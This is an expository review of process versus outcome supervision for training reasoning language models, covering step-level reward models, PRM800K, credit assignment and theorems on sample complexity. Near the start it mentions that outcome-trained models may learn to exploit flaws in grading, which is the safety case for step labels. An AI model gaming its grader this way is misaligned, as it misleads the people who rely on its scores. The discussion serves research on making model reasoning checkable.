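# Process and outcome supervision for reasoning models: is the advantage of step-level rewards informational or algorithmic?

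## Step labels, outcome labels and the question between them

Process supervision and outcome supervision are two ways of giving feedback to a language model that solves problems in steps. Outcome supervision gives one judgement per attempt, on its final result, while process supervision gives judgements on the individual steps. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer do better on many mathematical and logical tasks than models that answer at once, and training can improve that reasoning further if the developers can tell good attempts from bad.

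Step labels cost far more than outcome labels. A short script can compare a final answer with an answer key, but judging steps usually takes a person who understands the problem. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 step labels from human labellers. They also gave a safety reason for using step labels: process supervision directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, whereas a model that learns from outcomes alone may come to exploit flaws in the grading. That reason would hold even if outcome labels taught problem-solving equally well. The dispute is mostly about performance, and about whether step labels give a learner something that enough outcome labels could not.

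### One solution, labelled three ways

A bakery fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each, sells 50 rolls, packs the rest in bags of 2 and charges 3 dollars a bag. How much do the bags bring in? The right answer is 33 dollars. Suppose a model writes the four steps below and gets the subtraction in step 2 wrong.

| Step | What the model writes | Final answer only | Every step | Up to the first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
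| 1 | 6 × 12 = 72 rolls | no label | correct | correct |
| 2 | 72 − 50 = 32 rolls left | no label | incorrect | incorrect |
| 3 | 32 ÷ 2 = 16 bags | no label | correct | no label |
| 4 | 16 × 3 = 48 dollars | incorrect | correct | no label |

Steps 3 and 4 are awkward to label because they draw valid conclusions from a false number. A labeller who judges each step on its own marks them correct, as in the table. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) instead asked annotators to find the first step with a major mistake, then marked that step and everything after it as incorrect. Each label therefore records whether the solution is correct up to that step.

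Lightman and colleagues avoided the problem by labelling only up to the first mistake. These first-error labels are also easier to compare with outcome labels. On a correct solution, both kinds of label carry the same information, that every step is right. On an incorrect one, both show that there is a mistake, and the first-error label adds its location. The bakery solution has four possible locations, so this adds at most two bits; for a solution of H steps, it adds at most log₂ H bits. The extra information in any one label is therefore modest, and how useful it is depends on how easily a learner could find the location in some other way.

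A solution can also receive a "correct" outcome label despite faulty reasoning. If the model had made a second mistake that cancelled the first, it would have reached 33 and been labelled "correct". So besides being coarser than step labels, outcome labels measure something slightly different from sound reasoning.

The theory also depends on how step judgements combine into an outcome. If a correct step scores 1 and an incorrect one scores 0, the "every step" column reads 1, 0, 1, 1. An additive outcome is the sum of the step rewards, here 3. An all-success outcome is their product, here 0, because any incorrect step makes the product 0. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) defines the outcome as a sum. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) uses the product for tasks in which every step must be correct, and the bakery's answer key matches the product in this case.

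### States, actions, rewards

Both sides use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. A state is the situation in which the program has to choose an action. In the bakery problem, the state is the problem text plus any steps the model has written so far, and an action is the next step. The policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each state, and here the policy is the language model itself. The reward is a number that measures how well the program did, such as 1 for a final answer of 33 and 0 for any other answer.

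A trajectory is one complete attempt, written as a sequence of states and actions, and the horizon H is the number of steps in it. The bakery solution is a trajectory with H = 4. Much of the theory concerns a fixed set of trajectories from an earlier policy, called the reference policy. When a language model writes a step, the next state is the old text with that step attached, so the only randomness is in which step the model writes.

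Researchers can choose what counts as a step. Uesato and colleagues treat each line of a solution as one action, while *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) treats each token as one, which is also common. This choice changes the horizon, H. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts the length of a solution at about 500 tokens for grade-school problems and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. A result about how difficulty grows with H therefore has quite different consequences when the same solution is counted as four lines than when it is counted as several dozen tokens.

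### Reward models and their labels

A reward model is a second model, usually also a language model, that scores the policy's solutions. One use for it is best-of-N selection, in which the policy samples N solutions to a problem and the system submits the one the reward model scores highest. This does not change the policy. Lightman and colleagues evaluated their reward models only this way.

The other use of a reward model is to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. The policy writes solutions, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring solutions more likely. In one method Uesato and colleagues tried, the policy wrote 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one with the best score, continued from there to the end, and was then trained to imitate the resulting solutions. This use is more demanding than best-of-N because the policy changes during training and begins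 to write solutions unlike those the reward model was trained on.

An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from outcome labels to score whole solutions. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs to predict at every token whether the solution is correct, with the same target for all tokens of a solution, and used the prediction at the last token as the score. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step. Ranking whole solutions with a PRM requires combining its step scores into one number, and Lightman and colleagues did this by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. If a PRM gave the four bakery steps 0.98, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.60 (invented figures), the solution would score about 0.035 and rank below almost any sound solution.

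A PRM does not necessarily need step labels, because the form of the model is separate from the source of its labels, as Jia and colleagues stress. In the experiments of Uesato and colleagues, the ORM and the PRM both made a prediction after every step. The ORM's labels recorded whether the final answer was correct, while the PRM's labels recorded whether the steps so far were correct.

A PRM can also learn from outcome labels alone by using rollouts. A rollout is a completion that the reasoning model samples from a partial solution. If the model samples ten completions from the end of step 1 of the bakery solution, perhaps eight reach 33. If it samples ten from the end of step 2, which contains the wrong subtraction, perhaps one does, because the model happens to correct the error. The drop from eight to one is evidence of an error in step 2, even though nobody has read that step. The method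 requires a lot of extra sampling, an answer key, and the ability to restart the model from a chosen point.

### Credit assignment

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps caused a good or bad result. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to Marvin Minsky's 1961 work and describes it as learning the influence of an action on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. The limit on experience matters here because the problem would often be easy without it.

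Reinforcement learning has standard quantities for measuring this influence. Let R be the final reward, the only reward given, and let E be the average over the policy's possible continuations.

- The value of a state is the reward to expect from there on: V(s) = E[R | s].
- The Q-function gives the reward to expect after a particular action in that state: Q(s, a) = E[R | s, a].
- The advantage measures how much better the action is than the policy's average action in the same state: A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

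The rollouts above roughly estimate these quantities. After step 1, the value is about 0.8. The Q-value of writing "72 − 50 = 32" in that state is about 0.1, so this step has an advantage of about −0.7. All three depend on the policy that finishes the solution, so the same mistake would have only a slightly negative advantage for a model that always rechecked its subtractions. Advantage is thus related to correctness but not the same as it. A true but useless remark, for example, might have an advantage of zero.

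Several current training methods do not estimate the advantage of single steps. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples a group of solutions to one problem, compares each solution's reward with the group's average, and applies the result equally to every token of that solution. Zhang calls this a crude approximation that works for shorter trajectories. In the bakery solution, it discourages the correct multiplication in step 1 as strongly as the faulty subtraction in step 2. Across many samples, though, the errors partly cancel, because "6 × 12 = 72" also opens most of the successful solutions and is rewarded there, while "72 − 50 = 32" rarely appears in a successful one. Outcome labels contain information about steps, but it is spread over many trajectories, and how many are needed to gather it is an open question.

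### Three kinds of gap

Emadi compares the two kinds of supervision by giving the learner the same trajectories and outcomes in both cases and adding step labels in one. The learner can read every step either way, so outcome supervision leaves out only the judgements of those steps. The first question is how many more labelled trajectories a learner needs with outcome labels than with step labels to reach a policy or reward model of a given quality. The second is what causes the difference, if the learner needs more trajectories or does worse with the same number.

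Theorists care most about whether the overhead grows polynomially or exponentially with the horizon H. For 50 steps, H³ is 125,000, which is large, but 2^H is about a quadrillion, which rules the method out.

Three causes could produce the same disappointing benchmark result. An informational gap exists when outcome supervision needs more labelled trajectories than step supervision, however much the learner computes. Only further information, such as step labels, would close it. A computational gap exists when the outcome labels contain what the learner needs but no efficient learner can extract it, much as an encrypted message contains its text. Either step labels or unlimited computing power would close it. An algorithmic gap comes from the training method, and a better method would close it with the same labels and a realistic amount of computing.

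Learning that needs little data can still be impractical. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm that learns from outcome rewards with a polynomial number of samples under their assumptions, but each round requires solving an optimisation problem that they describe as computationally inefficient. A faster algorithm may exist, so this does not prove a computational gap. A theorem about sample numbers can therefore rule out an informational gap while leaving the other possibilities open.

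In the 2025 debate, the word "algorithmic" often covers both computational and algorithmic gaps. Jia and colleagues analyse statistical complexity, the amount of data needed, and contrast "algorithmic limitations" with "inherent statistical difficulties". Under that division, a poor training method and a problem that no efficient method can solve both count as algorithmic. A developer could improve a poor method, but could address the second problem only by buying step labels.

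### The main positions

Uesato and colleagues found that process and outcome supervision led to similar rates of wrong final answers on grade-school mathematics, but that sound reasoning steps required step feedback or a reward model that imitates it. Lightman and colleagues found that their process reward model clearly beat their outcome reward model on harder problems. They believe this is because step labels make credit assignment easier.

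Jia and colleagues proved that learning from outcome labels requires at most polynomially more data than learning from step labels when the reference policy's trajectories cover the relevant states and actions well enough. They concluded that any gap seen in practice is probably algorithmic. Chen and colleagues, a group that includes Jia and both of Jia's coauthors, studied learners that gather their own data. They concluded that outcome rewards suffice in a broad class of problems but require exponentially more samples than step rewards in certain others.

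Emadi argues that the barrier in long chains of reasoning is informational. Under his model, the information that the outcome carries about an early step decays exponentially with the number of steps that follow. He says his setting does not meet the conditions of the theorem by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues nearly the opposite for models that write out their thoughts while judging a solution. It holds that training on outcomes alone can lead such a model to track whether steps are valid, provided that the outcome depends closely on the steps and the input contains no shortcut for predicting the outcome.

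## The case that step labels supply missing information

The argument for step labels rests on credit assignment, or working out which steps led to a wrong answer. Lightman and colleagues consider this especially difficult for an outcome-trained model on hard problems. Most of the solutions a model writes to a hard problem contain an error, so an "incorrect" label is predictable and adds little information. A label marking the first error in the same solution also gives the location of the mistake.

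If step labels supply missing information, they should help little on problems that a model usually solves and a lot on problems that it usually fails. Two experimental studies preceded the theoretical work, one on grade-school problems and one on competition mathematics, and their results seem at first to fit this pattern.

### Grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They measured final-answer error, the share of the 1,319 test problems that a system gets wrong, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems in which the written reasoning contains at least one wrong step. To estimate trace error, annotators read solutions to 200 correctly answered problems for each system.

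The study trained policies in two main ways. In the process-based version, the model learned to imitate the dataset's human-written worked solutions. In the outcome-based version, the researchers showed the model five worked examples, let it sample many solutions to each training problem, trained it on those that reached the right answer, and repeated the cycle. At test time, each system generated 96 solutions per problem, then either chose the most common final answer by majority vote or used a reward model's scores to weight the votes.

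| What the policy learned from | How the system chose a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on right answers alone lowered final-answer accuracy by one to two points, but its effect on the reasoning was much larger. When an ORM chose the solution, the policy trained on right answers made a mistake on the way to a correct answer almost three times as often as the policy trained on human solutions. When the systems could decline to answer, skipping the 30% of problems on which the reward model's confidence was lowest cut the final-answer error rate about fivefold for the policy trained on human solutions,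 but only about threefold for the other. The researchers suggest that a reward model's confidence may be more reliable when the reasoning it checks is sound.

This is weaker evidence for step labels than it looks, because a person's worked solution shows the model correct steps that it might never have written, whereas a step label is only a judgment of a step the model did write. The closest comparison of labels is in the last two rows of the table, where the same policy wrote the solutions and only the reward model differed. In those rows, the PRM led by 0.7 points on final answers and 0.9 points on reasoning. The lead on reasoning is much smaller than the disagreement between annotators. The ORM's trace error was 8.3% if one annotator's objection counted as an error, and 0.6% if both had to object.

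The two reward models were so close partly because the ORM had, unexpectedly, learned much of the credit assignment from outcome labels alone. On a validation set of 913 steps, its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a valid step is easier for a model than working out the final answer internally. Using an ORM as the reward cut the trace error of the policy that had seen only five worked examples from 12.4% to 5.5%, close to the 3.8% of a policy trained with the PRM. The researchers warn that this may not carry over to other domains, because in mathematics a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer.

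The PRM also had few labels to learn from. Annotators labelled 1,560 solutions containing 9,856 steps, all from problems on which the majority vote had been wrong. With so little data, the researchers started the PRM from the trained ORM and adjusted it gently, so it was in effect an ORM with some step labels added. The ORM had learned from 96 sampled solutions for each of about 7,100 training problems.

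Uesato and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision reached a similar final-answer error with less label supervision, while Lightman and colleagues cite the same study as showing that process supervision needed less data. They are probably counting different things. A final answer takes one to four tokens to write and a worked solution takes hundreds, so outcome supervision required less labeling per problem. But the PRM needed labels on far fewer solutions than the ORM. That second comparison overstates the PRM's data efficiency, because the PRM started with what the ORM had already learned.

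### Competition problems

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, used a more capable model, far more human feedback and harder problems, which came from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. They started all the large models from a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback, then trained them further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text. They trained one copy, the generator, to put each step on its own line and used it to produce all the solutions for the large-scale experiments.

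Labellers saw a problem, the generator's solution and the correct final answer, but no reference solution, because the researchers did not want to bias them towards one route. They marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for cases such as a valid but unhelpful suggestion. In the main phase, they stopped at the first negative step. To qualify, a labeller had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The researchers collected 1,085,590 labels and kept about 800,000 after removing quality checks and unfinished work. This dataset, PRM800K, covers 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

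When choosing those solutions, the researchers looked for ones that their current best PRM rated highly but that ended in the wrong answer, because a solution with an obvious error wastes a labeller's time. Each of these convincing wrong solutions contains at least one step that the PRM misjudged. The researchers collected most of the data in ten rounds and retrained the PRM after each round. Choosing examples according to what the current model gets wrong is called active learning. Because of this selection, only 14.2% of the labelled solutions end in a correct answer, even though 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct.

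Training an ORM on the same data would have made little sense, since about six in seven solutions would have been labeled incorrect. The researchers instead trained it on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, graded mostly by an automatic check of the final answer. This training set was about ten times as large as PRM800K and shared no solutions with it. Adding the PRM800K solutions to the training set did not improve the ORM.

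The main test used 500 held-out MATH problems, and the generator produced 1,860 solutions to each. A second test repeated the comparison on recent American school and competition exams, with 100 solutions per question. The figures are the share of problems for which each method chose a solution with the right final answer.

| Test | Problems | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, held-out problems | 500 | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
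| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All recent exams | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

On MATH, the PRM outperformed the ORM by 5.8 percentage points, or 29 of 500 problems. Its lead grew with the number of candidate solutions. A larger pool contains more correct solutions to find but also more wrong ones to overrate, and the PRM was better at picking out the correct ones. Lightman and colleagues show in an appendix that the PRM was also ahead at every level of difficulty, so the hardest problems alone do not account for the result. The ORM scored lower even though it was trained on almost exactly what the test measured, the correctness of the final answer, while the PRM was trained on judgements of reasoning.

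Using recent exams guards against memorisation, because they appeared after the researchers had compiled the pretraining data. The study reports 224 questions in its text, but the counts in its table add up to 234. On all three AP exams, the ORM did worse than a majority vote, which needs no reward model. Every method scored lowest on the AMC competitions, where the PRM's lead over the ORM was also smallest, at about four points. If the credit-assignment argument is right, that lead should have been largest on the hardest exam, but the AMC's 84 questions are too few to settle the point.

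Later models have surpassed these scores. The 500 held-out problems became a standard test under the name MATH-500, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 scored 99.4% and 99.2% on it in Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark*. The best score in Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026) was 96.4%, by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated. GPT-5 scored 96.0% there, so its score differs more between the two evaluators than the leading models' scores differ within either one. A 5.8-point lead over a rival at that level would require a score above 100%. These high scores do not show which kind of label is better, because the models differ in size, data and training method.

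### The same solutions with three kinds of label

Lightman and colleagues did not consider the large-scale result a fair comparison of step and outcome labels, because the two training sets differed in size and in how their solutions were selected. Final-answer checking also accepts some solutions with faulty reasoning, which could harm an ORM for reasons unrelated to credit assignment.

Separating these factors with human labellers would have cost too much, so they used the large PRM as the labeller and trained much smaller models, whose pretraining had taken about 200 times less computing. A small generator wrote between 1 and 200 solutions per problem. The researchers then labelled each set of solutions in three ways:

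- step labels from the large PRM;
- outcome labels from the large PRM, which recorded whether it judged the solution correct as a whole;
- outcome labels from a check of the final answer.

Lightman and colleagues explain in an appendix that they used a 20% threshold to convert the large PRM's probabilities into definite labels. The three series of reward models were otherwise identical, and each model chose among 500 solutions per test problem.

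Step labels gave the best results at every training set size. Outcome labels from the large PRM came second, clearly ahead of final-answer checking at 200 training solutions per problem. The gap between the two sets of outcome labels measures the harm done by misgraded solutions. The gap between the step labels and the large PRM's outcome labels is more relevant to whether step labels supply missing information, because the same labeller judged the same solutions in both cases, and the step labels added the location of the error.

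The researchers published these results as curves, without a table of values. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a study of ways to improve models after pretraining, estimates the gain from process supervision at about 8%. This estimate is based on a chart that compares a PRM with two kinds of ORM. The study estimates that the gain is equivalent to that from roughly eight times more training compute.

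The fairer choice of outcome labels for the baseline depends on the question. Lightman and colleagues prefer labels from the large PRM because MATH probably exaggerates the problem of misgraded solutions, but they invite readers to decide for themselves. A developer who has only an answer key would get the weaker labels, so the larger gap is realistic for them. The large PRM's labels suit the theoretical question better because they come close to an all-success outcome.

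The small models also let the researchers measure the benefit of active learning. They trained a small PRM on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more per problem. From these they built a training set of 80% the most convincing wrong answers and 20% the most convincing of the remaining solutions, which the large PRM then labelled. Based on the slopes of the two curves, they estimate that selecting solutions this way made step labels about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random. The model trained on the largest set performed slightly below the trend, perhaps because that set used 200 of the 1,000 available solutions per problem and so had less variety. The researchers also tried retraining the small PRM along the way, but the process was unstable and brought no improvement.

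This kind of selection particularly suits step labels. If a developer picks a solution because its final answer is wrong, the outcome label is already known and adds nothing. A step label still adds the location of the error, which the current model probably cannot find in a convincing solution. An outcome learner would need a different strategy, such as choosing problems on which success and failure are about equally likely.

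### How much information a label carries

Entropy gives a precise measure of how little information another negative label adds. Suppose a solution has ten steps, each correct with probability p, independently of the others. The information in a label is its entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain the label is before anyone sees it. A label that is almost always "incorrect" has low entropy because an observer could usually guess it.

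The whole solution is correct with probability q = p¹⁰, so the entropy of the outcome label is

H(outcome) = q log₂(1/q) + (1 − q) log₂(1/(1 − q)).

With p = 0.9, q is 0.349. A "correct" label carries log₂(1/0.349) = 1.52 bits and an "incorrect" one carries 0.62 bits. The average, weighted by each label's probability, is 0.349 × 1.52 + 0.651 × 0.62 = 0.93 bits.

A first-error label has eleven possible values, one for each step and one for a solution with no error. The easiest way to find its entropy is to follow the labeller through the solution. Each step the labeller checks is right or wrong with probabilities p and 1 − p, which yields

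h(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits.

The labeller stops at the first error, so the average number of steps checked is (1 − p¹⁰)/(1 − p). The entropy of the label is the product of the two:

H(first error) = h(p) × (1 − p¹⁰)/(1 − p).

With p = 0.9 this is 0.469 × 6.51 = 3.05 bits. The same calculation for p = 0.7 gives the second column below.

| Quantity for a ten-step solution | Each step 90% reliable | Each step 70% reliable |
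|---|---|---|
| Share of solutions with no error | 34.9% | 2.8% |
| Average number of steps checked | 6.51 | 3.24 |
| Bits in the outcome label | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| Bits in the first-error label | 3.05 | 2.85 |
| Ratio | 3.3 | 15 |

When the model is less reliable, the first-error label loses very little information, while the outcome label loses four-fifths of its information. At 70% reliability, a single "incorrect" label carries only 0.04 bits, which quantifies a point Lightman and colleagues make in words. A "correct" label then carries more than 5 bits, but only about one solution in 35 receives one.

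If the reliability of each step stays the same, the contrast grows with the length of the solution. With 30 steps at 70% reliability, the outcome label carries about 0.0004 bits and the first-error label about 2.9, a ratio of more than 7,000. But the model would then solve the problem only once in about 44,000 attempts, so few developers would train on it. If they choose problems that the model solves half the time, the outcome label carries one full bit however long the solution is. The first-error label for 30 steps then carries about 3.4 bits, so the ratio is again close to its value in the first column of the table. Much of the disadvantage of outcome labels therefore comes from a low success rate, which developers can partly control by choosing suitable problems.

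Entropy is only an upper limit on how much a learner can gain from a label. A learner that already recognises faulty subtraction gains nothing from a label that locates a subtraction error, and a labeller's random mistakes add entropy but no useful information. Real errors are not independent, since a misreading of the problem can spoil several steps. Ten steps is also rather short for a MATH solution, since PRM800K has almost 11 labels per solution even though most of the labelling stopped at the first error. The calculation is useful for judging the rough size of a gap in data efficiency, and a ratio between 3 and 15 is large enough to matter in practice.

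### From better scores to missing information

The results show that step labels produced better reward models in these experiments, but it would take more evidence to show that outcome labels lack information a learner needs.

The study provides no direct evidence about the policy, because Lightman and colleagues did no reinforcement learning on the generator, which they describe as a deliberate limit. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) was less precise. It described a model trained by rewarding each correct step, which a reader could easily take to mean that the problem-solving model had learned from step rewards. The announcement also presented process supervision as having a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method performed better instead of worse, but limited this claim to mathematics. Lightman and colleagues did not test whether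 either advantage survives when the policy trains against the reward model.

The small-scale experiment trained each learner on the same solutions, so the PRM received more information. By the figures above, a set of ten-step solutions carries between 3 and 15 times as many bits with step labels as with outcome labels. A PRM that wins may do so simply because it had more information. To match the bits, researchers could train the ORM on several times as many solutions and check whether the gap closes.

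Lightman and colleagues have a reasonable defence of matching the two methods by number of solutions. In a field without an answer key, a person can certify a solution as correct only by looking for its first mistake, so marking where that mistake occurs takes about as much work as marking the whole solution right or wrong. They expect this to be the normal case in more complex domains, but it was not the case for MATH, where a script can grade the answers.

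In the large-scale experiment, the ORM had many more solutions than the PRM. If it trained on 100 solutions to each of the same 12,000 problems, it saw 1.2 million outcome labels. These carry about 1.1 million bits at 0.93 bits each, or a little over 220,000 at 0.19 bits each. The PRM's 75,000 step-labelled solutions carry about 230,000 bits at 3.05 bits each, and only about 260,000 even at 3.46 bits, the highest possible entropy for a label with eleven values. The ORM's labels thus held roughly as much information as the PRM's, or considerably more, but the ORM still did worse.

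This is the best evidence in the study that more outcome labels would not have closed the gap, at least with this way of training. It does not support the idea that the outcome labels contained too few bits. Several other explanations remain. Active learning had concentrated the PRM's labels on mistakes that were hard to spot. The PRM's labels came from people who understood the mathematics, while most of the ORM's came from a script that misgraded some solutions. The ORM's labels may also have held enough information that its training extracted badly, because it used the same target for every token in a solution. Only this last explanation is algorithmic, and the experiment cannot separate it from the others.

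The choice of labeller is another problem for the small-scale results. The large PRM had learned from 800,000 human step labels, so even its outcome labels drew on human judgements of individual steps. A developer who had only outcomes could not have produced those labels. The small PRM learned to imitate the large PRM's step judgements, which may be more consistent and easier to learn than people's. If so, the experiment overstates what human step labels would have achieved with the same small models.

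Lightman and colleagues suggest that Uesato and colleagues found little difference between process and outcome supervision because of the amounts they compared. In Lightman and colleagues' small-scale curves, a small amount of process supervision and a large amount of outcome supervision lead to similar performance, and the earlier study had compared roughly those amounts. This explanation is plausible, and it implies that enough outcome labels can substitute for step labels. Training on less informative labels should require more data, and no training method could eliminate that need entirely. Jia and colleagues' theorem allows for this, since it limits the extra data to a polynomial factor in the horizon. An experiment would contradict the theorem only if it showed, under the theorem's assumptions, that the number of outcome labels needed to replace each step label grows exponentially as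 solutions get longer. Neither of the two empirical studies measured how this number changes with length.

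## The case that outcome labels are enough

Jia and colleagues presented their polynomial limit on the number of trajectories needed with outcome labels at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The work is entirely mathematical. It ignores computing time, so the learner may search through candidate explanations of its data for any length of time.

### Two datasets and two measures of coverage

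The comparison uses two datasets containing the same n trajectories from the reference policy. The process dataset gives the step rewards r₁, …, r_H for each trajectory, while the outcome dataset gives only their sum, R = r₁ + … + r_H. Jia and colleagues scale the rewards so that this total always lies between 0 and 1. Learning from a fixed dataset is called offline reinforcement learning. The learner cannot collect new trajectories, and it has to find a policy with a high average total reward, which may be quite unlike the reference policy.

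Whether it can succeed depends on coverage. If the reference policy never took a certain action in a certain state, neither dataset shows what that action is worth. Theorists measure coverage by asking how much more often a target policy π does something than the reference policy did. They can ask this about single actions or about whole trajectories:

C_sa(π) = the largest value of P_π(s, a) / P_ref(s, a) over all steps, states s and actions a

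C_traj(π) = the largest value of P_π(τ) / P_ref(τ) over all trajectories τ

P_π(s, a) is the probability that π reaches state s and takes action a there, and P_π(τ) is the probability that it produces the whole trajectory τ. State-action coverage, C_sa, never exceeds trajectory coverage, C_traj, because P_π(s, a) is the sum of P_π(τ) over all trajectories that take action a in state s.

C_traj can be much larger than C_sa. In a ten-step game, for example, the player moves left or right at each step, and the state records only the step number. The reference policy chooses each move by a fair coin toss, while the target policy follows a fixed list of ten moves. At each step, the target makes the listed move with probability 1 and the reference makes it with probability 1/2, so C_sa = 2. The target produces the whole list with probability 1 and the reference produces it with probability (1/2)¹⁰,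 so C_traj = 1,024. Each additional step doubles C_traj but leaves C_sa at 2.

A reference policy that already resembles the target narrows the difference. If it makes the target's move 90% of the time, C_sa is 1.11 and C_traj is only 2.9 for ten steps. But C_traj still grows exponentially with the number of steps, reaching nearly 38,000 at 100 steps.

### An apparent exponential penalty

Suppose a learner fits a reward model to the totals from the coin-tossing policy, and the model's predictions have an average squared error of 0.0001, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.01. Any one list of ten moves makes up only 1/1,024 of the data, so the model could be wrong by 0.32 on a single list and exactly right on all the others, because 0.32² / 1,024 = 0.0001. If that list is the one the target policy produces, the learner's estimate of the target policy's value will be off by 0.32.

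Step labels seem to remove this danger. Each move occurs in half of the trajectories, so if the average squared error at a step is 0.0001, the error on either move is at most 0.014. These errors add up to at most 0.14 over ten steps and 0.42 over 30. By contrast, a single list of 30 moves is so rare that even the largest possible error on it would hardly change the average squared error.

Earlier theory was more pessimistic. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) studied learning only from a person's preferences between pairs of trajectories. Their algorithm needs a polynomial number of samples if the data cover the target policy, using a measure of coverage that is at most the trajectory-level one. They also proved lower bounds to show that such coverage is necessary, and presented the result as the first theoretical separation between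 learning from such preferences and learning from observed step rewards. In March 2025, a month after the preprint by Jia and colleagues, *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* still cited those lower bounds as proof that trajectory coverage is essential.

The disagreement comes at least partly from different assumptions about the reward. Zhan and colleagues let it be any function of the whole trajectory. In the ten-step game, such a reward could be 1 for one list of moves and 0 for the other 1,023. A learner that draws trajectories from the coin-tossing policy would then need about a thousand of them to see the winning list once. No algorithm could reduce that number, because the other lists give no hint of which one wins. Jia and colleagues assume that the outcome is the sum of step rewards, so the outcome of one list gives information about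 others.

### Filling in the missing step rewards

The table illustrates the effect of additivity in a three-step version of the game. It lists four trajectories with their true step rewards, which only the process dataset contains, and their totals, which are available to both learners. The last column gives step rewards that an outcome learner might infer.

| Moves | True step rewards | Total | One possible fit |
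|---|---|---|---|
| left, left, left | 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |
| right, left, left | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0, 0.2, 0.2 |
| left, right, left | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 |
| left, left, right | 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 |

Comparing the first two rows shows that moving right at step 1 lowers the total by 0.2. The third row shows that moving right at step 2 raises it by 0.1, and the fourth shows that moving right at step 3 lowers it by 0.1. The learner can then correctly predict the total for right, right, right, which it has never seen: 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.4.

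The fitted step rewards are wrong in every row because the fit has shifted 0.1 from step 1 to step 2. No amount of outcome data could correct this error, since the totals are unchanged. The error is also harmless, because every policy earns the same total under the fitted rewards as under the true ones. An outcome learner therefore only needs step rewards that add up correctly for any policy it might choose, even if they don't match the step labels.

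In the ten-step game, a baseline and the effect of switching each of the ten moves determine all 1,024 totals. A dozen or two varied trajectories with exact totals would usually be enough to find these eleven numbers. The problem looked exponentially large only because counting whole trajectories ignores what they have in common.

Jia and colleagues turn this idea into a general method for converting outcome data into process data:

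1. Set aside part of the dataset. From a class of candidate reward models, each of which assigns a number to every state and action, choose the one whose sums best match the recorded outcomes. The measure of fit is least squares, the sum of (r̂(s₁, a₁) + … + r̂(s_H, a_H) − R)² over the trajectories.
2. Go through the remaining trajectories and write the chosen model's value r̂(s, a) next to each step, where the process dataset would have had the true reward.
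3. Give the completed dataset to any offline algorithm that expects step rewards, and use the policy it returns.

The result is in effect a process reward model trained without step labels. *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Wise Reward* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) had already used least squares for the fitting step, dividing trajectory totals into step rewards. It proved that its algorithm's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, with only polynomial dependence on H in a standard linear setting. This was evidence against an exponential penalty three years before the work of Jia and colleagues. The 2022 guarantees cover one algorithm, and only for wide two-layer neural networks and environments that are linear in a known set of features. The conversion by Jia and colleagues works with any finite class of reward models and leaves the choice of offline algorithm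 open.

### How many trajectories are enough

Let J(π) be the average total reward of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) the same average computed with the fitted rewards. Suppose the class contains K candidate reward models and the true one is among them. Theorem 1 then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π satisfies

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) × √(C_sa(π) × log(K/δ) / n),

where n is the number of trajectories used for the fit and the sign ≲ leaves out a constant factor. The error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, as it does in an opinion poll. It grows with the size of the model class only through a logarithm, and the coverage term is C_sa, the same one that matters for a learner with step labels.

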